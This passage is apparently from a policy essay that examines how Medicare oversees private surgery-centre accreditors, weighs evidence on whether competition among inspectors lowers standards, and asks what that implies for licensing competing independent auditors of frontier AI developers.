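CMS first tried observing accreditors' surveys between June 2018 and August 2019, covering 30 surveys in 17 states, including ten at surgery centres. The observers saw problems with the accreditors' methods that a second inspection could not have revealed. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some used yes/no checklists, which can miss subtle problems that run through a whole facility, and some may have accepted a staff member's word without checking it against records or practice. Some surveyors spent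 so long meeting managers that they ran short of time for interviews and observation. A second pilot began in October 2023, in which a contractor observed the surveys.

The new measure resolves the timing objection, because everyone is in the building on the same day. But it leaves out a lot, because it records only whether surveyors examined a condition, not whether they judged it correctly. Suppose an AAAHC surveyor examines infection control at Tarrow Creek, following every step of the procedure, and still doesn't notice the reused syringe. The old method would have counted a miss if the state later found the problem. The process disparity rate would be zero, because the surveyor examined the condition. An observer might notice the syringe, and CMS could then act against the centre, but the rate would still be zero.

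Surveyors may also work more carefully when a federal observer is present. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed surveys, but it saw few of the same surveyors twice in the pilot and decided that this was not happening. That is some reassurance about which surveyors are sent, but it does not show whether an ordinary surveyor works more carefully when observed. Look-back surveys didn't have this problem because the accreditor's team had finished before the state's arrived.

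Under the new rule, observers are supposed to arrive without warning the accreditor. In the pilot, CMS did warn accreditors, because both teams had to enter together and survey dates often changed at the last minute. CMS hasn't solved this problem and says it may have to use some discretion in enforcing the requirement. One accreditor complained that observers marked it down for not using the observers' preferred methods. CMS agreed that personal preference should not affect scores and pointed to its process for reconsidering them.

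In June 2026 CMS was still writing about what it would do once the observation programme "resumes", so apart from the pilot, it has not routinely sampled accreditors' work since 2020. States have continued to investigate complaints.

### Penalties

If CMS's reviews show that an accreditor's programme falls short, CMS can open a formal review under part 488 and put the programme on probation for up to 180 days. Within 60 days of the end of probation, CMS must decide whether the programme now complies, and it can withdraw approval if not. It can withdraw approval immediately if the programme puts patients in serious danger. When CMS withdraws approval, the accreditor's clients can keep their Medicare status for up to 180 days if they apply promptly to another approved accreditor.

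It is unclear how often CMS has put an accreditor on probation or withdrawn its approval. Its usual response to poor results seems to have been much milder. According to the final rule, CMS staff used to deal with them in conversation or by letter, without requiring a specific plan of correction. Withdrawal would also be drastic, because if AAAHC lost its approval, all its deemed surgery centres would have to find another accreditor or turn to the state agencies.

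CMS described removing a facility's deemed status as one of the "few tools we have" for keeping accreditors up to standard. This is an odd tool, because removal hurts the facility directly but hurts the accreditor only if it damages the accreditor's reputation.

The 2026 rule adds a penalty between a letter and probation. An accreditor whose scores are below a CMS threshold will have ten business days to submit a plan of correction. The plan must include specific actions, a timetable, a way of monitoring progress and the name of the person responsible. CMS will publish the plan once it is acceptable. One commenter strongly opposed publication, arguing that it would expose accreditors to lawsuits and could influence which accreditor facilities choose. CMS replied that facilities should be able to consider an accreditor's performance when choosing one.

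### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule

In September 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* reported concerns about accreditors' surveys and the consulting services some accreditors sold. CMS opened an investigation, asked for public comments in December 2018, and published a proposed rule, CMS-3367-P, in February 2024.

The main concern was that an accreditor could sell a facility advice on passing a survey and then carry out the survey. The advice could include a mock survey, with a written report of everything the facility needed to fix. An accreditor that later failed the same facility would be admitting that its advice had not worked, and might lose a consulting client. CMS accepted that consulting can improve care, but noted that facilities can buy it from firms that are not involved in accreditation.

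CMS proposed to ban accreditors from selling consulting to a facility before its first survey, in the 12 months before a renewal survey, or in response to a complaint about the facility. An accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees would be barred from surveying a facility if they had an interest in it currently or within the previous two years. The proposal also covered much of what is described above, including published plans of correction and observed surveys.

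AAAHC supported some of this, including the idea of a process disparity rate, but it objected to a lot of the rest. These were some of its main objections and what happened to them:

| AAAHC's objection in 2024 | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Look-back surveys are subjective | CMS dropped them |
| Copying Medicare's exact wording into accreditors' standards would cause confusion | CMS kept the requirement |
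| Surveys can't be wholly unpredictable, because centres know when their accreditation expires | CMS kept the requirement |
| The five-region test could keep out new programmes | CMS kept it unchanged |
| Compulsory CMS courses for surveyors would raise costs that patients eventually pay | CMS kept the courses and changed the record-keeping |

AAAHC also argued that the changes would cost each accreditor more than $2.5 million even by CMS's own estimates, which it thought were far too low. CMS had allowed 200 hours for revising the crosswalk but only two for rewriting all of an accreditor's standards, which does look like a mistake. AAAHC has an interest in fewer rules, but it is also well placed to know how long rewriting its standards takes.

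CMS had asked whether an accrediting organisation's board members and advisers should be free to have an interest in a facility that it accredits. AAAHC said that the volunteers on its board are experienced medical professionals, and that it could not do its work without people like them. It preferred that members disclose their interests and stay out of particular decisions, rather than that any such interest be presumed a conflict. CMS's list of people barred from a facility's survey under the final rule includes owners, surveyors, other employees and their immediate families, but does not mention volunteer board members.

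CMS issued the final rule in June 2026. According to CMS, it bans accreditors from conducting mock surveys for facilities they accredit, both before a first survey and within 12 months of a renewal. CMS (2026) told accreditors to explain the changes to their clients. In *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), ACHC told its clients that the rule would have very little impact on them and that it had always kept its survey dates unpredictable.

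The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027. Until then, federal regulations allow an accreditor to sell a surgery centre a mock survey and carry out the real survey the following month.

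## Does competition among accreditors raise standards or lower them?

The ban on mock surveys will leave a larger conflict of interest in place, because centres will still choose and pay their accreditors. How much harm this does depends mainly on what a centre gains from a respected accreditor and how likely anyone is to notice a lenient survey. The health-care evidence is too weak to settle the question. Research on pollution audits, car emissions tests and credit ratings is better, and most of it suggests standards fall when clients choose their inspector and nobody checks the inspector's results.

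### Why it could go either way

New competitors can bring new methods, as DNV Healthcare did. In 2008 it became the first organisation in more than 30 years to win CMS's approval to accredit hospitals, according to *DNV granted deeming authority from CMS*. Its president, Yehuda Dror, explained in *SDS accreditation update* that DNV had combined Medicare's conditions with ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards first used in industries such as manufacturing and aerospace. An accreditor with no serious rival has less reason to try a new approach. New accreditors also bring more surveyors, which helps centres that would otherwise wait for a state inspector. Competition should hold down fees too, although outsiders can't easily check this when an accreditor such as AAAHC gives prices only by estimate.

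But a new accreditor also has to win clients. In a comment on HealthBlawg's *DNV new kid on the deeming block* (2008), someone who appears to have worked for DNV promoted its "collaborative, non-confrontational survey process". That might attract hospitals whether it means that surveyors patiently explain problems until staff understand them or that they let problems go to avoid arguments.

Accreditor shopping can happen without bribery or dishonesty, because an accreditor is easier to satisfy if its surveyors usually choose the milder grade for a deficiency. But a monopoly doesn't guarantee strictness. Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo* describes criticism that the Joint Commission rarely revoked a hospital's accreditation, even after serious malpractice, and much of this criticism dates from before it had a major rival.

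Suppose Tarrow Creek's accreditation is about to expire and it can renew with either of two invented accreditors, Ashlock and Merriden. Both charge $15,000 for three years, and Medicare accepts both. Ashlock is strict, and satisfying its surveyors would cost the centre $60,000 in repairs and staff time. Merriden's surveyors overlook more, so the centre would spend only $20,000, but one serious fault would remain. If government inspectors found the fault, it would cost the centre $300,000 in lost Medicare work and emergency repairs.

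| Situation | Cost with Ashlock (strict) | Expected cost with Merriden (lenient) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trusts the two equally, and the government never checks | $75,000 | $35,000 | Merriden |
| Insurers pay Ashlock's clients $50,000 more, and the government never checks | $25,000 | $35,000 | Ashlock |
| Equal trust, and an 11% chance that the government finds the fault | $75,000 | $68,000 | Merriden |
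| Equal trust, and a 20% chance that the government finds the fault | $75,000 | $95,000 | Ashlock |

The 11% is roughly a centre's chance of having a validation survey during a three-year term, at the 2019 rate. With these invented costs, Ashlock becomes the cheaper choice only if that chance exceeds about 13%. CMS has done hardly any routine validation surveys since 2020, so a centre renewing today is probably closer to the first row.

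If leniency wins Merriden 200 extra clients, it gains $3 million in fees over three years. If CMS withdrew its approval, Merriden might lose $30 million of Medicare business, so a 10% chance of withdrawal would cancel out the gain. But a 10% chance is hard to believe if CMS usually responds to poor results with a conversation or a letter.

The example leaves out owners who want a strict survey because it might save a patient or prevent a lawsuit. It also assumes a centre with a lot to fix. A well-run centre might need to spend only $5,000 more on work to satisfy Ashlock than to satisfy Merriden, so a small bonus from insurers would be enough to make it choose Ashlock. Ashlock would gradually attract the better centres. Patients at those centres would do better than patients at Merriden's even if Ashlock's surveyors had never improved anything, which makes studies of accreditation hard to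 interpret.

### Patient outcomes

There is little research on surgery centres themselves. One fairly direct study, covering Florida in 2004, compared centres accredited by AAAHC and the Joint Commission with unaccredited centres that relied on state oversight. The researchers linked surgery centre records to hospital records to identify patients who were unexpectedly hospitalised within 7 or 30 days. They examined the five most common procedures, including colonoscopy and cataract removal, and adjusted for patients' characteristics and how often each centre performed the procedure.

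Colonoscopy patients at centres accredited by the Joint Commission were 10.9% less likely than those at unaccredited centres to go to hospital within 7 days of the procedure, and 9.4% less likely within 30 days. The researchers found no differences for the other four procedures and reported no advantage for centres accredited by AAAHC. With five procedures, two time limits and two accreditors, they made about 20 comparisons, so one or two chance differences would not be surprising. The 30-day result is a bit too strong to dismiss as chance, but the data are more than 20 years old and come from one state.

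A later study of outpatient vein clinics is more encouraging. According to *Longitudinal impact of Intersocietal Accreditation Commission vein treatment center accreditation*, clinics that fell short of the accreditor's standards when they applied did better afterwards, with greater improvement in patients' symptoms and fewer procedures per patient. Clinics that already met the standards changed little. Accreditation may help mainly the weaker clinics, but clinics that start out unusually bad often improve without accreditation, and all the clinics studied had chosen to apply.

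Hospitals provide much more data. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2018) examined 4.2 million Medicare admissions to 4,400 hospitals. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the hospitals, other private bodies had accredited 490, and state agencies had inspected the remaining 1,063. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, type and location.

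| | All accredited | State-inspected | Joint Commission | Other accreditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
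| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. The gap in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, which missed the strict threshold of 0.0125 they had set to account for multiple comparisons. The gap in medical readmissions easily met that threshold. They were right to be cautious about the deaths, but the data don't rule out a real gap of 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal. The comparison between the Joint Commission and its rivals is more relevant to competition, and it shows almost no difference.

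The Joint Commission published a formal rebuttal accusing the researchers of methodological errors (Porter covered the dispute in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*). In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) noted that 135 of 170 published analyses, or 79%, favoured accreditation or certification and only four went against it. Counting papers is a poor way to weigh evidence, because researchers and journals are keener to publish positive results. Many studies also measure whether hospitals follow procedures that accreditors check, rather than whether patients get better. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for the Joint Commission, compared hospitals on 16 measures of care in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*. Lam and colleagues describe the advantage they found for accredited hospitals as marginal.

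Pellegrini also argued that studies should focus on the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. This is fair, because an improvement such as a better fire door saves no lives in a year without a fire.

A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies that looked at patients' outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no effect, and none found overall harm. But the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only the Joint Commission and a Danish programme, and several other studies found no such link.

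Two studies found few differences in outcomes between hospitals with different accreditors. Kato and Zikos (2022), in *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, examined death and infection rates at 2,764 hospitals with three different accreditors. After they controlled for features such as staffing and teaching status, the only remaining difference was that the death rate for chronic lung disease was about 0.2 percentage points higher at DNV's hospitals than at the Joint Commission's. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 97 large DNV hospitals with 946 large Joint Commission hospitals on 24 measures. Only the heart failure death rate differed significantly, at 11.7% for DNV and 11.1% for the Joint Commission.

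Neither result is convincing. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Kayfes found no significant difference for lung disease, and Kato and Zikos found none for heart failure after their controls, so neither study confirms the other's one finding. Kayfes also did not control for differences between hospitals, and the study's tables give two different sepsis-care figures for the same Joint Commission hospitals (63.0% and 59.8%). Still, DNV visits every year and the Joint Commission usually every three years, so one might have expected a difference large enough to appear even in rough data.

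### What these comparisons leave open

All of these studies compare facilities that chose how to be inspected. In the *BMJ* data, 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Adjusting for size helps, but researchers can't adjust for everything that makes a hospital both safer and more likely to pay for accreditation, such as managers who care about safety. Lam and colleagues expected the remaining differences to make accreditation look better than it is.

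Comparing accredited facilities with state-inspected ones is also a poor way to test whether inspection works, because both had to meet the same federal conditions. If accredited and state-inspected hospitals do equally well, both kinds of inspection might be equally useful, or both might be useless.

More importantly, none of these researchers compared places with more competition to places with less. Similar results across accreditors could mean that CMS's minimum requirements kept them all up to standard, or that competition lowered them all to the same level.

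*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients who arrived at 1,984 hospitals during a Joint Commission survey week with patients who arrived in the three weeks before or after. Hospitals don't choose the date of an unannounced survey, so the two groups should be similar, and they were. In survey weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or slightly more than one death per 1,000 patients, though the margin of error includes gaps close to zero. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was about three times as large.

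Staff apparently take more care when surveyors are in the building, and patients benefit. But the improvement disappeared once the surveyors left, so one visit every three years may not change how a hospital works. It is also unclear whether a visit from a more lenient accreditor would have had the same effect.

### Hospitals before and after 2008

A before-and-after comparison should be more informative, and Congress made one possible in 2008. On 15 July it overrode President Bush's veto of the Medicare bill that ended the Joint Commission's special status (AORN, *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*). The Joint Commission now had to apply to CMS like other accreditors (MDedge, *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight*), and it had 24 months to win approval.

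The review changed the Joint Commission's standards. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Approval of the Application by the Joint Commission* (2009) lists dozens that the Joint Commission revised or added to match Medicare's. For example, it added a requirement for an infection control officer and revised its standards so that hospitals would keep medical records for at least five years. Many hospitals were presumably doing these things already. In the same issue of the Federal Register, CMS put QUAD A's surgery centre programme, then known as AAAASF, on probation for 180 days. After the 2008 law, CMS could threaten the Joint Commission's hospital programme with the same penalty.

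Competition came more slowly. DNV won approval in September 2008, only two months after the law passed. CMS's reviews usually take longer than that, so DNV had almost certainly applied before Congress acted. The law removed the legal advantage of DNV's main rival, but it was not what let DNV into the market. Another accreditor, the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality, followed in 2011, but Kato and Zikos found only 13 of its hospitals in their 2018 data.

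The Joint Commission is still by far the largest hospital accreditor. Kayfes counted 3,781 hospitals with its accreditation and 367 with DNV's. One reason may be that switching accreditors is inconvenient. HealthBlawg noted in 2008 that some contracts between hospitals and insurers referred to specific Joint Commission standards, so a hospital that moved to DNV would have to get those contracts rewritten.

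Nobody seems to have published a study of whether hospital quality changed because of the 2008 law. Schmaltz and colleagues' data end in 2008, and Barnett, Olenski and Jena's begin that year. Even a clear improvement would be hard to explain, because CMS gained power over the Joint Commission at about the same time as the Joint Commission rewrote its standards and DNV entered the market. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then authorised programmes that can change a hospital's Medicare payments by up to 6% depending on its results, according to Kato and Zikos. Those programmes could easily have influenced hospitals more than their choice of accreditor did.

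### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause serious pollution must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system barely worked. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them. Yet the rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

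With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly selected half for a different arrangement:

- each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of doing the job properly;
- independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
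- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

At plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low reading. The new system made false passes 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions.

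This is the strongest evidence of the three, because random selection rules out the possibility that cleaner plants had chosen stricter auditors. The four changes took the choice and payment of the auditor away from the client and added checks. The researchers made them all together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random, which a regulator could also do for AI audits, might have done little without the repeat measurements. The researchers also didn't vary the number of competing auditors. Private auditors did much more honest work under these changes, so a regulator with this problem doesn't necessarily have to replace them with its own staff.

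### Car emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) directly studied the effect of the number of competitors. Private garages in New York test cars' emissions for a fixed price, so they can't attract drivers by charging less. But a garage can pass a car that should fail and hope the grateful owner comes back for repairs.

The researchers analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 facilities. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little less than 0.1 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this increase means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, but additional rivals continued to make a difference up to about the fifth. On this evidence, going from two accreditors to four could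 matter, as well as going from one to two.

Garages were not located at random, so those in busy areas may differ from isolated ones in other ways. But some findings are hard to explain without competition. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones, although new garages with no rivals were stricter than average. A new accreditor that badly needs its first clients may face similar pressure.

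Bennett and colleagues also found that competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on later ones. Federal guidelines make the test easier to manipulate on the older cars. A fairly small tightening of the test seems to have removed most of the harm.

This suggests that competition will do the most damage where a standard leaves room for judgement. An accreditor would struggle to excuse a centre that ignored a sprinkler failure for longer than the ten hours allowed. It could much more easily be lenient about whether nurses had followed "recognized standards of practice".

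### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies in the safer "investment grade" category when Fitch's market share was low, but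 only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Simple shopping probably doesn't explain this, because almost every bond that Fitch rated also had ratings from Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may be the reason. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it for years, and a new rival reduces those profits. If they are right, competition can weaken the concern for reputation that is supposed to keep accreditors honest.

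The result is open to dispute because Fitch's growth wasn't random. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this partly by predicting Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share alone. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the finding and considered the opposing view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations to please clients. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The effect of competition seems to depend on who the new rival is and how much pressure regulators apply.

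### Can outsiders tell accreditors apart?

A New York driver gains nothing from taking a car to a garage known for strictness. A surgery centre might gain from a strict accreditor, as in the second row of the Tarrow Creek table, but only if insurers, employers or patients treat accreditors differently.

At least one outside organisation distinguishes between the four accreditors that CMS accepts for Medicare. The Leapfrog Group, which large employers founded to push for safer health care, publishes safety ratings of surgery centres. According to its *Accreditation Standards*, a centre accredited by AAAHC or the Joint Commission gets the top score on five measures, which include using a safe-surgery checklist and always having a clinician with advanced life-support training present. A centre accredited by QUAD A or ACHC gets "Not Available" on all five, the same as a centre that sends no proof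 of accreditation.

This gives centres a reason to choose AAAHC or the Joint Commission, though it is unclear how many insurers or patients look at the ratings, and so how much money the top score is worth. It is also weak evidence that these two accreditors are stricter. Leapfrog uses the heading "Recognizing Rigorous Accreditation Processes" on its page but does not explain there why it left out the other two. They may have weaker standards on these five subjects, or Leapfrog may not have reviewed them.

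Accreditors can also advertise their own accuracy. DNV told potential clients that it had by far the lowest disparity rate among hospital accreditors in fiscal year 2018. The rate is a crude measure, but DNV evidently thought some hospitals would want an accreditor that misses fewer deficiencies. It could make this claim only because CMS had published the figures.

Leapfrog's method also has a weakness, because it no longer collects separate data from surgery centres on the five measures and accepts an accreditation certificate instead. For example, Leapfrog Group's *Identification and Mitigation of Patient Safety Risks* states that a centre meets the standard for identifying and reducing risks to patients if it is accredited by either AAAHC or the Joint Commission. If either accreditor became more lenient, its clients would still get the top score.

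## What could several competing accreditors offer for AI oversight?

Inspectors tend to become lenient when their clients choose them and nobody checks their results, so competition alone is a poor reason to copy the surgery centre system for AI. Supporters of licensed private auditors give other reasons, but some of these support something slightly different, such as making industry pay, and one holds only if there are far more companies than inspectors.

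### The system, part by part

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between surgery centre accreditation and the oversight of AI developers, so the matches in the table below are our own. Writers on AI have usually looked to other industries. For example, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on American accounting oversight, British financial regulation and ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees.

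*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) comes closest to the surgery centre model, with an example from medical devices. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, private firms audit manufacturers, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the firms' reports. Officials also sit in on some audits, much as CMS plans to do with surveys. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing firms and 2,711 participating manufacturers, an average of nearly 200 per firm.

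| Part | Surgery centres | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CMS | The Commerce Department, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act |
| Binding conditions | The 14 Conditions for Coverage | None that sets a common level of safety; developers write their own frameworks |
| Accreditors | AAAHC, the Joint Commission, QUAD A and ACHC | IVOs, which might grow out of existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research |
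| Survey | An unannounced visit at least every three years | Tests of models and reviews of records, with no agreed method |
| Deemed status | Medicare treats the centre as meeting its conditions | In some proposals, a court presumes that a certified product complied with the law |
| Validation | State resurveys until 2020, observed surveys in future | None in operation; several proposals to recheck auditors' work |

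The biggest gap is in the second row. An AI regulator could license four IVOs now, but it would have no standards of its own to compare with theirs in the crosswalk.

Fathom's proposal also has only a fairly loose equivalent to deemed status. Tarrow Creek depends on deemed status for most of its income. Fathom proposes a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would assume a certified product complied until someone proved otherwise, but a developer that didn't want this protection could keep selling its models without it. A law that made verification compulsory would close this gap.

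A two-day survey is also a much smaller job than an AI audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI, from an audit with a fixed time limit to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

The Joint Commission, one of the four surgery centre accreditors, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026 for health-care organisations that use AI. Healthcare Dive describes it as recognising organisations that manage data, bias, safety and staff training well. It does not cover the companies that build the models.

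### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back at least to December 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, released the first version of their proposal. The proposal built on a more general model in Hadfield's 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. Clark now works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

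Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, begin with two problems. Legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call the technical deficit. Governments often respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, but then engineers employed by the regulated companies end up making political choices, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a more useful product. This is the democratic deficit. Their solution divides the work as follows:

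1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them, and can switch.
4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because each keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcome the government sets. CMS's rule that no accreditor may be less strict than Medicare has the same purpose.

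But CMS also gives its accreditors detailed conditions, whereas a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's model would receive only the goal and would work out what companies must do to reach it. It might write rules or build software that monitors every car on the road. It would have far more discretion than AAAHC has, and more room to be lenient without anyone noticing.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that opted in and met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) credits him with helping to come up with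 the idea of independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Fathom then turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In earlier comments to a California working group, Fathom had called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". In Fathom's current model, the government sets the outcomes, IVOs develop the technical criteria and test against them, and developers build the products. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act uses the term "IVO" for its licensed auditors.

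Fathom first promoted a system that developers could choose to join. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written in June 2026, it argues that the stakes are too high to leave participation optional where the harm could be catastrophic. It would keep the system voluntary for more ordinary harms to people and property.

### Expertise and cost

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could develop good regulatory technology even if they recruited top engineers, because public employees lack the incentives and support to take risks on new products. A private market could attract investors and people who already work on safety inside AI companies. In the 2019 version, they even imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to form a start-up that sold regulatory services.

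This would move expertise out of the companies quickly, but the new inspectors would be judging their former colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they evaluate. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, raises a related worry that AI companies might buy such start-ups.

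Having several accreditors could also make a shortage of experts worse. Suppose only 24 people in the country can judge whether a model would help someone make a more dangerous virus, and a proper assessment needs a team of eight. A single organisation that hired them all could run three teams at once. If four competitors hired six each, none could field a full team. They could share staff, and Kalkar and colleagues would allow consortia and specialist subcontractors. But the same few specialists might then assess every developer's models, whichever accreditor the developer chose.

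A private body can probably pay better than a government agency with salary caps. This is a good reason to have a body outside the civil service, but it doesn't justify having four, since the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a private non-profit with no competitors.

The argument from cost has a similar weakness, because a government can charge an industry for inspections without letting it choose the inspector. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but the agency still does the reviews. It seems fair that AI companies with billions in revenue should pay for checks on the risks they create, as surgery centres do. Kalkar and colleagues want them to pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the IVO.

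Industry payments do not cover the cost of supervising the inspectors either. Clark and Hadfield use Boeing as a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, and a 2015 government investigation found that one federal inspector was responsible for almost 400 of these employees and had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Boeing's staff were far less independent than an outside accreditor would be, but the same shortage of federal inspectors could happen in any system where a legislature delegates the work without funding the supervision.

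### Rival methods and spare accreditors

A better argument for having several accreditors is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI developer, and a single accreditor that chose a poor method now might keep it for years. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be.

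Competing accreditors could try different ways of testing AI systems. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop where speakers pointed out that typical tests use a handful of prompts, while some failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three would check whether the training data represented the whole population, three would run statistical tests on the system's results, and one would ask jury-like panels of ordinary people whether the system treated people fairly.

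This matters less for surgery centres, where surveyors have decades of practice and published guidelines for much of what they check. For AI, it may be the best reason to prefer several accreditors to one.

A regulator learns from rival methods only if it can compare them. Suppose one accreditor passes Quillmoor's model after a short test, and another fails a different company's model after a week of long conversations. The regulator couldn't tell whether the second test was better or the second model was worse. To find out, it would need both accreditors to test the same model, but in the surgery centre system each centre normally uses one accreditor at a time.

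Differences in method also make it easier for companies to shop for an auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which looks at audit systems in other industries for lessons about AI, warns that without standardisation companies can "shop around" for favoured auditors. Quillmoor would have reason to prefer the short test. Fathom expects competition among IVOs to produce a "race to the top on evaluations", but the evidence from other industries suggests that this happens only if a regulator checks results or customers care which accreditor a company used.

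Having several accreditors also keeps the regulator from depending on one. If AAAHC lost CMS's approval, its clients could go to three others, so CMS could at least carry out a threat to withdraw approval. Credit ratings show that licensing several firms may not be enough. The US government approved ten rating agencies, but Moody's and S&P still dominated the market. Clark and Hadfield point out that a threat to remove their approved status was hard to believe because so many financial rules and contracts relied on their ratings.

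Four accreditors could also all make the same mistake. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture". If all four accreditors recruited from the same group, they might well overlook the same dangers.

### Four accreditors and six developers

Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise "perhaps five or ten regulators" instead of, say, 1,000 companies. This is the most obvious attraction of the surgery centre system, where the ratio is even better.

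The numbers are very different for frontier AI. The comparison assumes that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September divide themselves among four accreditors, and that each company has an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require of very large developers. The surgery centre column uses the 2019 figures and today's four accreditors.

| | Surgery centres | Frontier developers |
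|---|---|---|
| Organisations with accreditation | 1,803 | 6 |
| Accreditors | 4 | 4 |
| Organisations per accreditor | About 450 | 1.5 |
| Inspections a year | About 600 | 12 |
| Government rechecks a year, at the 2019 rate | 67 | 1 or 2 |

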